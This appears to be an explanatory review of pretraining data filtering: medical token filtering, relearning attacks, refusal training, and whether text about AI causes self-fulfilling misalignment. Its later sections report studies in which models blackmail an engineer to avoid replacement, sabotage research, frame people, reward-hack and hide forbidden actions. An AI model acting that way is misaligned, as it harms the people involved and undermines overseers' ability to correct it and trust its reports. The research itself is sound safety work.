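One article in the labelled data describes a hydroponic greenhouse and briefly mentions illnesses such as *E. coli* and salmonella. A document filter has to keep or drop the whole article. Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering out only the medical tokens and keeping the rest of the article.

With loss masking, the model still reads the word "salmonella", but training doesn't adjust its parameters to make that word more likely. Token removal goes further and replaces the word with a placeholder. Masking keeps the sentence readable, but the model may learn something about medical words by using them to predict the words that follow. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in sentences.

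To compare token and document filters fairly, they trained 521-million-parameter models with each type of filter at different strengths, removing between 3% and 50% of the text. At the same loss on medical papers, the token-filtered models had a lower loss on biology papers than the document-filtered models.

### Labelling millions of tokens

Nobody has a large collection of text with each medical word marked, so Rathi and Radford made one using the roughly 16,000 features of a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B. One Claude model wrote a short description of what each feature responds to, and another decided whether the description was medical. Rathi and Radford then discarded features with unreliable descriptions, which left 600 medical ones.

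A token counts as medical if at least two of these features are active on it at four standard deviations above their average. Two are required because a broad feature, such as "references to health and medical information", can also respond to biochemistry. The label then spreads to neighbouring tokens that activate any medical feature at all, and keeps spreading until no more tokens qualify. The label can therefore cover all of "insert the catheter", not just the last word.

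Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers trained a small classifier on 8.2 million tokens to reproduce the labels. It combines a model that reads from left to right with one that reads from right to left, because the words on both sides of "virus" show whether it refers to a disease or a computer program. The final version, with 224 million parameters, had an F1 score of 0.89 on web pages. ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters, scored 0.81, so training on the right kind of text seems to matter more here than size.

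### Measuring the effect in compute

A rise in loss is hard to interpret, so Rathi and Radford converted it into wasted compute. They took the medical loss of a filtered model and asked how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. If the filtered model used compute $C_f$ and the unfiltered one would need $C_b$, then

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}, \qquad \text{where } L_b(C_b) = L_f(C_f)$$

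$L_b$ and $L_f$ are the medical losses of the unfiltered and filtered models. The formula in the paper's appendix inverts the ratio, but the reported figures follow this definition.

Suppose the medical loss of unfiltered models falls by a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute, from 4.00 at $10^{18}$ operations to 3.20 at $10^{19}$ and 2.56 at $10^{20}$. A filtered model trained with $10^{20}$ operations has a medical loss of 3.58. An unfiltered model would reach that loss with about $3.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations, halfway between the first two points on a logarithmic scale. The slowdown is $10^{20}$ divided by $3.2 \times 10^{18}$, or about 32.

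At 1.8 billion parameters, the measured slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. The slowdowns are much larger than the increases in loss because loss falls slowly with compute. On the made-up curve, losses of 1.4 and 2.4 times the unfiltered model's give slowdowns of 32-fold and 7,000-fold.

The figure of 7,000 is also less certain than that of 30. The largest model used only about 890 times as much compute as the smallest unfiltered model in the main experiments, a 61-million-parameter model. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore seems to require extending the curve well below that model's compute. We can be fairly confident that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text worse than an unfiltered model a thirtieth of its size, but not that the slowdown is exactly 7,000.

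### Larger models lose more

Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models, even though a larger model could learn more from whatever the filter missed. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters when they left Lisp code and papers on cybersecurity and nuclear physics out of the training data. They suggest that small models improve on every subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which they can do from any text. Larger models already know this, so more of their improvement comes from text on the subject itself, which the filter removes.

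The trend also appears in models that learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data and tested how well the models ranked the effects of mutations. As model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, rank correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved almost equally.

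All of these models are small by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful in the prompt.

### Medical exams and health questions

Loss is a slightly unfair measure of token filtering, because masking directly stops a model from learning to predict medical words. Rathi and Radford therefore trained their largest models on the multiple-choice format and tested them on multiple-choice questions. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, the filtered models scored around chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology but had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. The smaller models were too weak to give useful results on these exams even without filtering, so the evidence that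 filtering works better on larger models comes from loss alone.

They also trained the models to chat and asked them common health questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. The token-filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, but the size of the gap is unclear because the paper's text gives a factor of 4 for relevance and coherence and 10 for correctness, while a figure caption gives factors of 3 and up to 20. The filtered models answered general requests nearly as well as the unfiltered one.

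The model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes when asked how adults get botulism. It wrote about temperatures below freezing when asked how to tell a cold from Covid. So a model without medical knowledge may still answer medical questions, and some of its answers sound confident. Wrong answers could be acceptable if the question were about bomb-making, but they would be dangerous for someone who was ill, which is one reason to teach filtered models to refuse.

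### When the labels are wrong

The classifier disagrees with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. To test how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random and trained new models. Even a few extra errors made filtering much less effective, though further errors added less and less harm.

A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold, though this also removes more harmless text. That matters less for a larger model, which can learn the harmless subjects from the text that remains. In models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter filters gave a better balance between loss on medical text and loss on other text as the models grew, although they made the models somewhat worse at everything.

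The labels needn't be very detailed either. A token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents was only slightly worse than one trained on labels for each token. The larger token classifier could also become more accurate than the much weaker classifier that labeled its training data, which matters for subjects where no existing model can label text reliably. Document classifiers didn't improve on the classifiers that labeled their data.

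Missing labels are harder to deal with. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their data and treated the rest as harmless, the filtered model did as well on the removed subjects as an unfiltered model trained with 85% as much compute, a slowdown of only 1.2 times.

Their own method, GRAM, worked better than filtering when labels were missing. It adds a small module to each layer for each restricted subject and directs much of what the model learns about that subject into the module, which the developer can later delete. With half of the labels missing, deleting the modules left the model equivalent to an unfiltered one given 60% of the compute, a slowdown of about 1.7. Roland and colleagues think unlabelled text on a subject mostly updates the module that already specialises in it. GRAM can also produce versions for different users from one training run, whereas filtering needed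 five runs in their main experiment.

Rathi and Radford also found that filtering was around ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training.

### How much text restores the knowledge?

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model's loss. For comparison, they did the same with a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method similar to circuit breaking. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with tokens removed needed 13 times as much medical text as the RMU model, the one trained with masking needed 3 times as much, and the document-filtered one needed 1.5 times as much. By this measure, token removal was about nine times as resistant to relearning as document filtering.

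A follow-up, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026), rebuilt the medical experiment with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters and found a much smaller advantage. Glarou and Jaggi also tried training against medicine: every 50 steps of pretraining on the filtered corpus, they took one step that made some of the removed medical documents less likely. The table shows the results for their largest models. The loss columns give the change from an unfiltered model, and the two middle columns measure loss on the correct answers to test questions.

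| Method | General text | Biology answers | Medical answers | Medical tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token removal | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with training against medicine | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

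Token removal was only about twice as resistant as document filtering here, though the models were smaller and the training settings different. It also wasn't clearly more precise, since it did about 2.4 times as much damage to medical knowledge as document filtering did and 2.3 times as much to biology knowledge. This doesn't refute Rathi and Radford, who compared the two methods at equal medical loss, because a document filter strict enough to match token removal on medicine might have harmed biology more.

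Training against medicine resisted recovery best, but Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that all the methods could be undone with little training data. The model with tokens removed recovered after about 230,000 tokens, and even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. By the end of a longer attack, training against medicine had also lost its advantage over token removal on medical test questions.

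Maiwald and colleagues estimate that their 3-billion-parameter protein model could also be restored cheaply, by fine-tuning it on the missing viral proteins for no more than about $80. An attacker would still need those proteins.

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. These shares are hard to compare because the studies set the amount of pretraining differently. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same number of tokens, so the share rises whenever the absolute amount of fine-tuning does. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining, which lowers the share.

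### Teaching filtered models to refuse

Rathi and Radford expected that a model without medical knowledge might be harder to control on medical questions, because it wouldn't recognise them. To test this, they fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models on health questions paired with one-sentence refusals and ordinary requests paired with normal answers. They tested the models on new questions of both kinds, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

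The model trained on token-filtered data refused health questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Removing medical knowledge therefore made the model easier to align, in the narrow sense that the same refusal training taught it the intended rule more effectively.

The other filters didn't help. The model trained with masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one, and the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. When the researchers trained the models to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence, document filtering worked somewhat better, but still clearly less well than token removal.

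Refusing an entire subject is among the simplest aligned behaviours. The experiment didn't test whether a model could give safe general advice and refuse only the risky details, or whether a clever prompt could get around the refusals. The ordinary requests were general, so we don't know how often the model would refuse harmless biology questions, which are the most likely to be mistaken for medical ones. Neither Glarou and Jaggi nor Roland and colleagues tested refusal training, so this result still needs an independent replication.

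### Telling unfamiliar words from familiar ones

Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered model only has to learn to refuse when it meets unfamiliar words, without really recognising medicine, because token removal leaves it with hardly any training on medical words. An unfiltered model knows medical words as well as any others, so it has to learn which subject to refuse.

This would explain why masking didn't help, since medical words still appear in a masked model's input throughout pretraining. It may also explain the trouble with document filtering. Many medical words remain in the documents the filter keeps, so they are neither clearly familiar nor clearly new to the model.

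The researchers tested the idea with linear probes. Probes could separate medical from other tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the remaining gap shrank as the models grew. But probes were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease in token-filtered models than in unfiltered or document-filtered ones. We would expect this if all of medicine is equally unfamiliar to a token-filtered model.

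The probes support the explanation but don't settle it. The test within medicine used only 61-million-parameter models, while the refusal test used models 30 times larger, and larger models might separate the two fields better. A probe also shows only that the activations contain some information, which the model might not use when it refuses. A more direct test would be to ask the refusal-trained model about another subject missing from its training data. If unfamiliarity triggers refusals, the model should often refuse those questions too.

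Some indirect evidence comes from ordinary models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals due to ignorance with refusals due to harm. They wrote 213 sets of closely matched prompts. A set might include a request for the phone number of an invented person, which the model can't know, and one for a real person's private number, which it shouldn't give. Each also had a similar version that the model should answer.

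The two kinds of refusal shifted the models' activations in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. But a probe trained to detect questions the model couldn't answer was only 58% to 63% accurate at detecting harmful ones, where guessing gives 50%. A probe trained on harmful requests was 80% to 86% accurate at detecting unanswerable questions. So detecting what a model doesn't know is a poor way to detect what it shouldn't help with. If the filtered models refuse because medicine is unfamiliar, we shouldn't expect that to make them refuse harmful requests about familiar subjects. An attacker who fine-tuned a model on medical text might also weaken its refusals by making the words familiar.

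### Why toxicity is different

Li and colleagues found that some toxic text in pretraining made models easier to detoxify. Rathi and Radford argue that this is consistent with their own result. Most words in an insult are common, so even a model trained only on polite text has seen them. To avoid insulting people, the model has to judge how someone is using familiar words, and it learns less about that if it has never seen abuse. By contrast, a model can recognize a medical question by a single unfamiliar word.

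O'Brien and colleagues had made a similar distinction between knowledge and propensities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does too, concluding that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

Behaviours are also hard to remove by filtering fine-tuning data. In an experiment described in the post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, researchers ranked 25,000 fine-tuning documents by how much each seemed to contribute to a given behaviour, removed the top 10%, and retrained the model. For every behaviour except refusal, this worked no better than removing 10% of the documents at random. The model presumably learned a little of each behaviour from many documents, so no small group of them was essential.

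Many dangerous subjects lie somewhere between medicine and toxicity. Attacking a computer system and defending one require much the same knowledge and vocabulary, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as a case where it is still unclear how well filtering can work. If Rathi and Radford are right about unfamiliar words, a developer could filter all cybersecurity out of the training data and easily train the model to refuse the whole subject. But a model that has to help defenders and refuse attackers would need to know the subject well enough to tell them apart.

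## Text about AI: does it make models behave as it describes?

The web contains many descriptions of AI systems, from HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to the deceptive models in safety researchers' papers. A language model that learns to predict this text also learns how AIs usually act in it, and the model may act the same way when a developer tells it that it is an AI assistant. Writing about dangerous AI could therefore make AI more dangerous, a hypothesis known as self-fulfilling misalignment. In the phi-1.5 toxicity test, Falcon produced a continuation in which a self-aware AI plans to kill the humans. This is what the hypothesis predicts, but it is only one completion.

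The hypothesis relies on out-of-context learning, in which a model applies something from its training text to a situation that looks quite different. For example, a model trained on many articles about AIs that resist shutdown might itself resist shutdown, even if no conversation in its training data showed an assistant doing so. Alex Turner, Joe Carlsmith and others discussed the idea in essays before Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test, pretraining models on data that differed only in its text about AI.

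### Pretraining on good and bad examples

The 6.9-billion-parameter model had four main versions. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most mentions of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, roughly 1% of the total. One version's synthetic documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

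Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the test questions from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety. For each of these questions, Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents of each kind. For the question about designing a successor, a document might be a news report on an AI that builds its successor to the developers' specification and explains why it rejected the alternative. Claude wrote the other 1,503 questions from a textbook, and these had no matching documents. They test whether the effect extends to new scenarios, although their format is the same.

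The filter used a word list to remove any page that contained a term such as "Skynet" or "OpenAI", or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". Tice and colleagues wanted it to catch all 230 labelled examples of AIs or similar beings in conflict with people, and accepted that it would also remove harmless pages. The list includes "transformer", for example, so it probably removed some pages about electrical equipment. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data.

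The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The post-training scores come from a prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant", which is the closest match to the prompts used for the base models.

| Training text | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
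| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Ordinary, with bad examples | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Ordinary, with good examples | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| Filtered, with good examples | 4% | 4% | 11% | 9% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, which was just as strong on the textbook questions as on the article questions. Bad examples made the base model only slightly worse on the article questions and no worse on the textbook questions. They did much more harm when they came late in training. When they appeared only in midtraining, the base model chose the misaligned action on 67% of article questions and 60% of textbook questions. When the same documents appeared in a short extra run after midtraining, the figures were 74% and 68%. Both good and bad examples can therefore affect answers about new scenarios.

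The filtering result is the best evidence about the effect of existing web text, because the filter only removed text that people had already published, whereas Tice and colleagues wrote the synthetic documents to match their questions. Filtering cut misaligned choices by about a third on one set of questions and almost half on the other. This is probably not because the filtered model knew too little about AI to understand the questions, since its score should then have moved towards 50%, the result of guessing.

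The gap may be slightly exaggerated. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores 50% whatever its other tendencies. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest bias for one position, which would have pulled its score up a little towards 50%.

### What lasted through post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training on millions of example conversations. Afterwards, a prompt describing the assistant as "helpful, honest, and harmless" reduced misaligned choices on the article questions to 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the one trained on good examples, so the good examples still helped. Post-training hardly changed the ordinary model's score under this prompt.

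Post-training made the model with good examples slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the safety conversations, which were mostly about users asking for harmful things, and the test questions, which were about AIs that deceive people or seek power.

The model trained on bad examples throughout ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, at 27% compared with 41%. Tice and colleagues suggest that it had learned to represent bad behaviour clearly, making it easier to train away, as with the 4chan text that made models easier to detoxify. But that doesn't explain why timing should matter so much. The two models trained on bad examples late finished at 47% and 48%, somewhat worse than the ordinary model. Each model was trained only once, at a cost of about $35,000 for a full run, so some of these differences could be luck.

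The effect of the good examples also survived further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions. But the good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment. All four main models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. For example, when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model trained on good examples recommended "absolute censorship".

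A comparison with other open models suggests that a model can also get a low misalignment score without good examples. OLMo 3 7B, whose post-training Tice and colleagues had partly copied, was trained without their documents. Under the same prompt, it chose the misaligned action on 14% of article questions and 10% of textbook questions, almost the same rates as their best models. But it was much more capable than their models, and its developers had added reinforcement learning. The documents may therefore have given a weakly trained model a benefit that more thorough ordinary training also provides.

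### Cost, timing and fiction

Tice and colleagues tested capabilities after post-training with seven benchmarks, on which the ordinary model averaged 49%, the filtered one 48% and the one with good examples throughout 45%. Most of the loss was on two tests. ARC-Easy fell from 85% to 74%, and PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, fell from 66% to 55%. The model with bad examples scored as low on PIQA, so the good behaviour in the documents doesn't seem to be the cause. Adding any large set of documents may have disturbed a data mixture that its makers had tuned to such benchmarks. Adding these documents also changed the order of the training data.

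Developers can add the documents after ordinary training, so they could try the method on an existing base model without repeating pretraining. In one version, the model finished its ordinary training and then trained on another billion tokens, half of them good examples. It chose the misaligned action on 1% of article questions before post-training and 14% afterwards, close to the 12% for the model that had seen about ten times as many synthetic tokens. This version's average capability score was 47%.

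The kind of document mattered more than the timing. Tice and colleagues also tried about 880 million tokens of stories about good AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Despite this volume, the stories worked much less well than the targeted documents. Much of a story is plot and scenery, so it contains less about how an AI should act. But the targeted documents were also much closer to the test, which Tice and colleagues accept may be the main reason they worked better.

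### A larger model and more realistic tests

If the documents mainly taught the model how to answer one type of question, the benefit should fade on other tests. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested this. Its first author, Tomek Korbak, had earlier developed conditional training, which labels bad text instead of removing it.

The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained the first on 230,000 of the good documents from Tice and colleagues' dataset, about 340 million tokens, the second on the same number of bad ones, and the third on neither. They then trained all three to reason, first on examples and then through reinforcement learning on maths, code and other questions with checkable answers. They left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the documents' effect. The three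 versions performed equally well on tests of science and programming.

On the original two-option questions, the version trained on good documents did best and the one trained on bad documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than before, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models were much better aligned on these questions than the 6.9-billion-parameter models, which left less room for improvement.

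The order did not hold across seven chat tests. These checked, among other things, whether the model followed OpenAI's published rules, deceived users in conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic, or blackmailed someone who planned to replace it. The versions trained on good and bad documents got similar scores on five of the seven. Training on good documents led to a better score on the blackmail test, but training on bad documents led to a better score on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being.

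Both versions did at least as well on every chat test as the one without documents. OpenAI suggests that documents about alignment make the subject more salient to the model, whether the AIs in them behave well or badly. The documents may also have made the model better at recognising alignment tests, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The agentic tests give models tasks with several steps. Some check whether a model secretly breaks rules or underperforms on purpose. Others set impossible coding problems, such as one that requires a solution far shorter than any that could work, so a model can pass only by cheating. Averaged over these tests, the three versions didn't differ significantly. Good documents gave the best results on two tests, one about colluding with other agents and one about falsifying logs, but the worst on a test about checking long documents.

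The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain the results:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Synthetic documents | 5.5 billion tokens throughout training, or 0.5 billion late | 0.34 billion tokens after pretraining |
| Other text in the same stage | Yes | No |
| Post-training | Conversations and preference pairs, some about safety | Reasoning training, with none about safety |
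| Behavioural tests | Multiple-choice questions | Multiple-choice questions, chats and agentic tasks |

The most important difference between the experiments is probably their tests. The results agree on the one test both experiments used, and the smaller models weren't capable enough for realistic agentic tasks. The larger experiment therefore doesn't refute the earlier findings, but it suggests that a low score on the two-option questions is weak evidence of how a model will act elsewhere.

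The number of documents could also matter. OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens may be too few, though half a billion tokens late in training had been enough to change the smaller model's answers greatly. Reasoning may also have weakened the effect. The larger model had to reason before it answered, while the smaller base models gave only a letter, so their answers depended more on first associations.

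Leaving out safety training made the comparison cleaner but also less like real development. Documents might have little effect by themselves but still make later alignment training work better, which an experiment without that training couldn't detect.

### The same cheese, different values

Li, Wichers and colleagues tested that possibility at Anthropic in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). A model spec is a document describing how a developer wants its model to behave. Their method trains a model on synthetic documents about its spec, after pretraining and before the usual fine-tuning on example conversations.

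The extra stage is there because examples can have several explanations. Suppose a model learns from conversations in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. The assistant might like cheap, widely available things, or American things, or just cream cheese. The conversations alone don't determine which lesson the model should apply to other subjects.

Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote two specs that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained a copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents came to prefer affordable art, transport and fashion, and the other took more pro-American positions on political questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect. The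 documents therefore changed what the models learned from the same cheese conversations.

The more serious test was for agentic misalignment, in which a model acts unethically to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model runs a company's email, learns that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations with no tools. The spec's discussion of self-preservation explained why fear of termination can distort judgment and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

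| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The documents helped Qwen2.5 a great deal but Qwen3 much less, because conversations with reasoning had already removed most of Qwen3's misalignment. With more fine-tuning data, Qwen3's misalignment fell close to zero with or without the documents. Li, Wichers and colleagues take this as a sign that the documents' benefit might not last through heavy reasoning training, which is roughly what happened in the larger model built like o4-mini.

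The documents were very useful when fine-tuning data was scarce. Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer example conversations with the documents than without them to reach the same misalignment rate. For Qwen3, the factor was 60 when the conversations had no written reasoning and 10 when they did. These figures don't count the 41 million tokens of documents, but generating documents may be easier than collecting good demonstrations.

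A further experiment compared three specs with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one also explained the values behind each rule, and one used the same amount of extra text to make the rules more detailed. Both additions reduced misalignment, but explanations were better at stopping models from misusing a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations.

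This is better evidence that the documents affect behavior than the two-option questions, because the models had to act in a long task unlike their fine-tuning data. But the spec dealt directly with fear of replacement, the motive the test was designed to provoke. The results don't show whether the same documents would stop a model from cheating on a coding task.

### Training Claude on reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried related methods on Claude models and investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Their explanation, which is close to self-fulfilling misalignment, is that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so when the model was given tools and placed in a dramatic situation, it drew on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in stories.

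Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged a rival's research more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name, which suggests that safety training attached good behaviour partly to the character called Claude. The model still misbehaved fairly often under its own name, so the change of name can't fully explain the misbehaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce misaligned behaviour by training on scenarios like those in the test. They measured the average rate of such behaviour across three situations in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

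| Fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with good actions and ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Thousands of examples of the right action had little effect when the replies didn't explain why it was right. To get better explanations, the researchers told the model that wrote the replies to think about matters such as honesty and human oversight, then removed this instruction before training.

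In the advice data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant helps them think it through. The assistant has no tools and isn't under threat, yet 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated audit, whereas training on the near-copies hadn't improved the audit results, a difference that the blackmail scenario alone would not have revealed.

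Quality here means how closely a reply follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's explanation of how Claude should act and why. Claude drafted each piece of advice, then rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting step, the misalignment rate was 19%, only slightly lower than with no training. This is one of the clearest cases where careful editing mattered more than the number of examples.

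Kutasov and colleagues then trained base models on documents about the constitution mixed with stories about admirable AIs, and gave them a small amount of ordinary chat training afterward. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The starting rate was higher than in the previous experiment because it counts only blackmail, and probably also because these models had much less safety training than the finished Claude Sonnet 4.

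Models also learned the constitution's content better from documents than from conversations with the same information. But they answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. So a model can learn what its developer wants the assistant to value without fully adopting that character.

About 12,000 of the stories, or 30 million tokens, showed characters who set healthy boundaries or stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding them to the other documents reduced misaligned behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, although none of these stories targeted the test scenarios. This seems to conflict with the poor results for the rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*. Anthropic's stories narrate the character's reasons at length, which might explain the difference, and a larger model may also be better at applying a general lesson from fiction. Kutasov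 and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter, and suggest that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

The benefits lasted through reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. In the experiment with the model similar to o4-mini, reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers, which is closer to most capability training. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

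Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Even so, Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The documents may still have helped, since nobody knows how the same models would have behaved without them. But good results in a few fictional dilemmas are evidently not enough to predict how a model will behave in real tasks.

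### Should developers filter out text about AI?

Tice and colleagues don't recommend filtering descriptions of bad AIs out of training data as a general policy. Once good examples were in the data, filtering reduced misaligned choices on the article questions from 9% to 4% in base models, but only from 12% to 11% after post-training. When the prompt didn't describe the assistant, the filtered model was slightly worse.

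Filtering could also weaken models considerably in ways the seven capability tests didn't measure. A model trained without this text would learn little about deception, reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing the intended task) or the methods for detecting them. It would be worse at helping researchers make AI safer and at explaining the risks to policymakers or the public. Pasting papers into the prompt could help it answer questions about them, but suggesting a new experiment takes a broader grasp of the field.

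Training a model without text about AI might even make it harder to align. Developers' rewards are never perfect, so most models will sometimes earn a reward by cheating, which is called reward hacking. What a model learns from this may depend on how it understands the cheating, just as training on insecure code did little harm when the user had asked for the code as a teaching example. A model that knows about reward hacking might learn only that one task has a faulty test, while a model that doesn't might learn more generally that it is the kind of assistant that cheats. Nobody has tested this by comparing models trained with and without text about AI.

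The personality tests give a small hint of the problem. Before post-training, the filtered model scored worse than the ordinary one on questions about manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, and its answers were closer to random. Tice and colleagues think it had a poor idea of how an AI should behave. The good examples supply that idea, often by showing an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. *Safety Pretraining* similarly rewrote unsafe pages with explanations instead of only deleting them.

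Narrow filtering is easier to defend than broad filtering. Detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help the model work out when someone is watching. Tice and colleagues suggest that a developer might remove these accounts but keep general discussion of AI risk. The developer could supply them separately to the researchers who need them, as with hazardous biology, but a model that can search the web might still find them.

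How much it helps to filter text about AI or add good examples depends on where misalignment comes from. If a model deceives people mainly because it is imitating AIs in stories, better stories should help a great deal. But an agent with almost any goal can achieve more of it by avoiding shutdown and gaining resources, and a capable enough model could work that out without having read about it. Filtering would then do little, and the behavior rewarded in the rest of training could outweigh the good examples.
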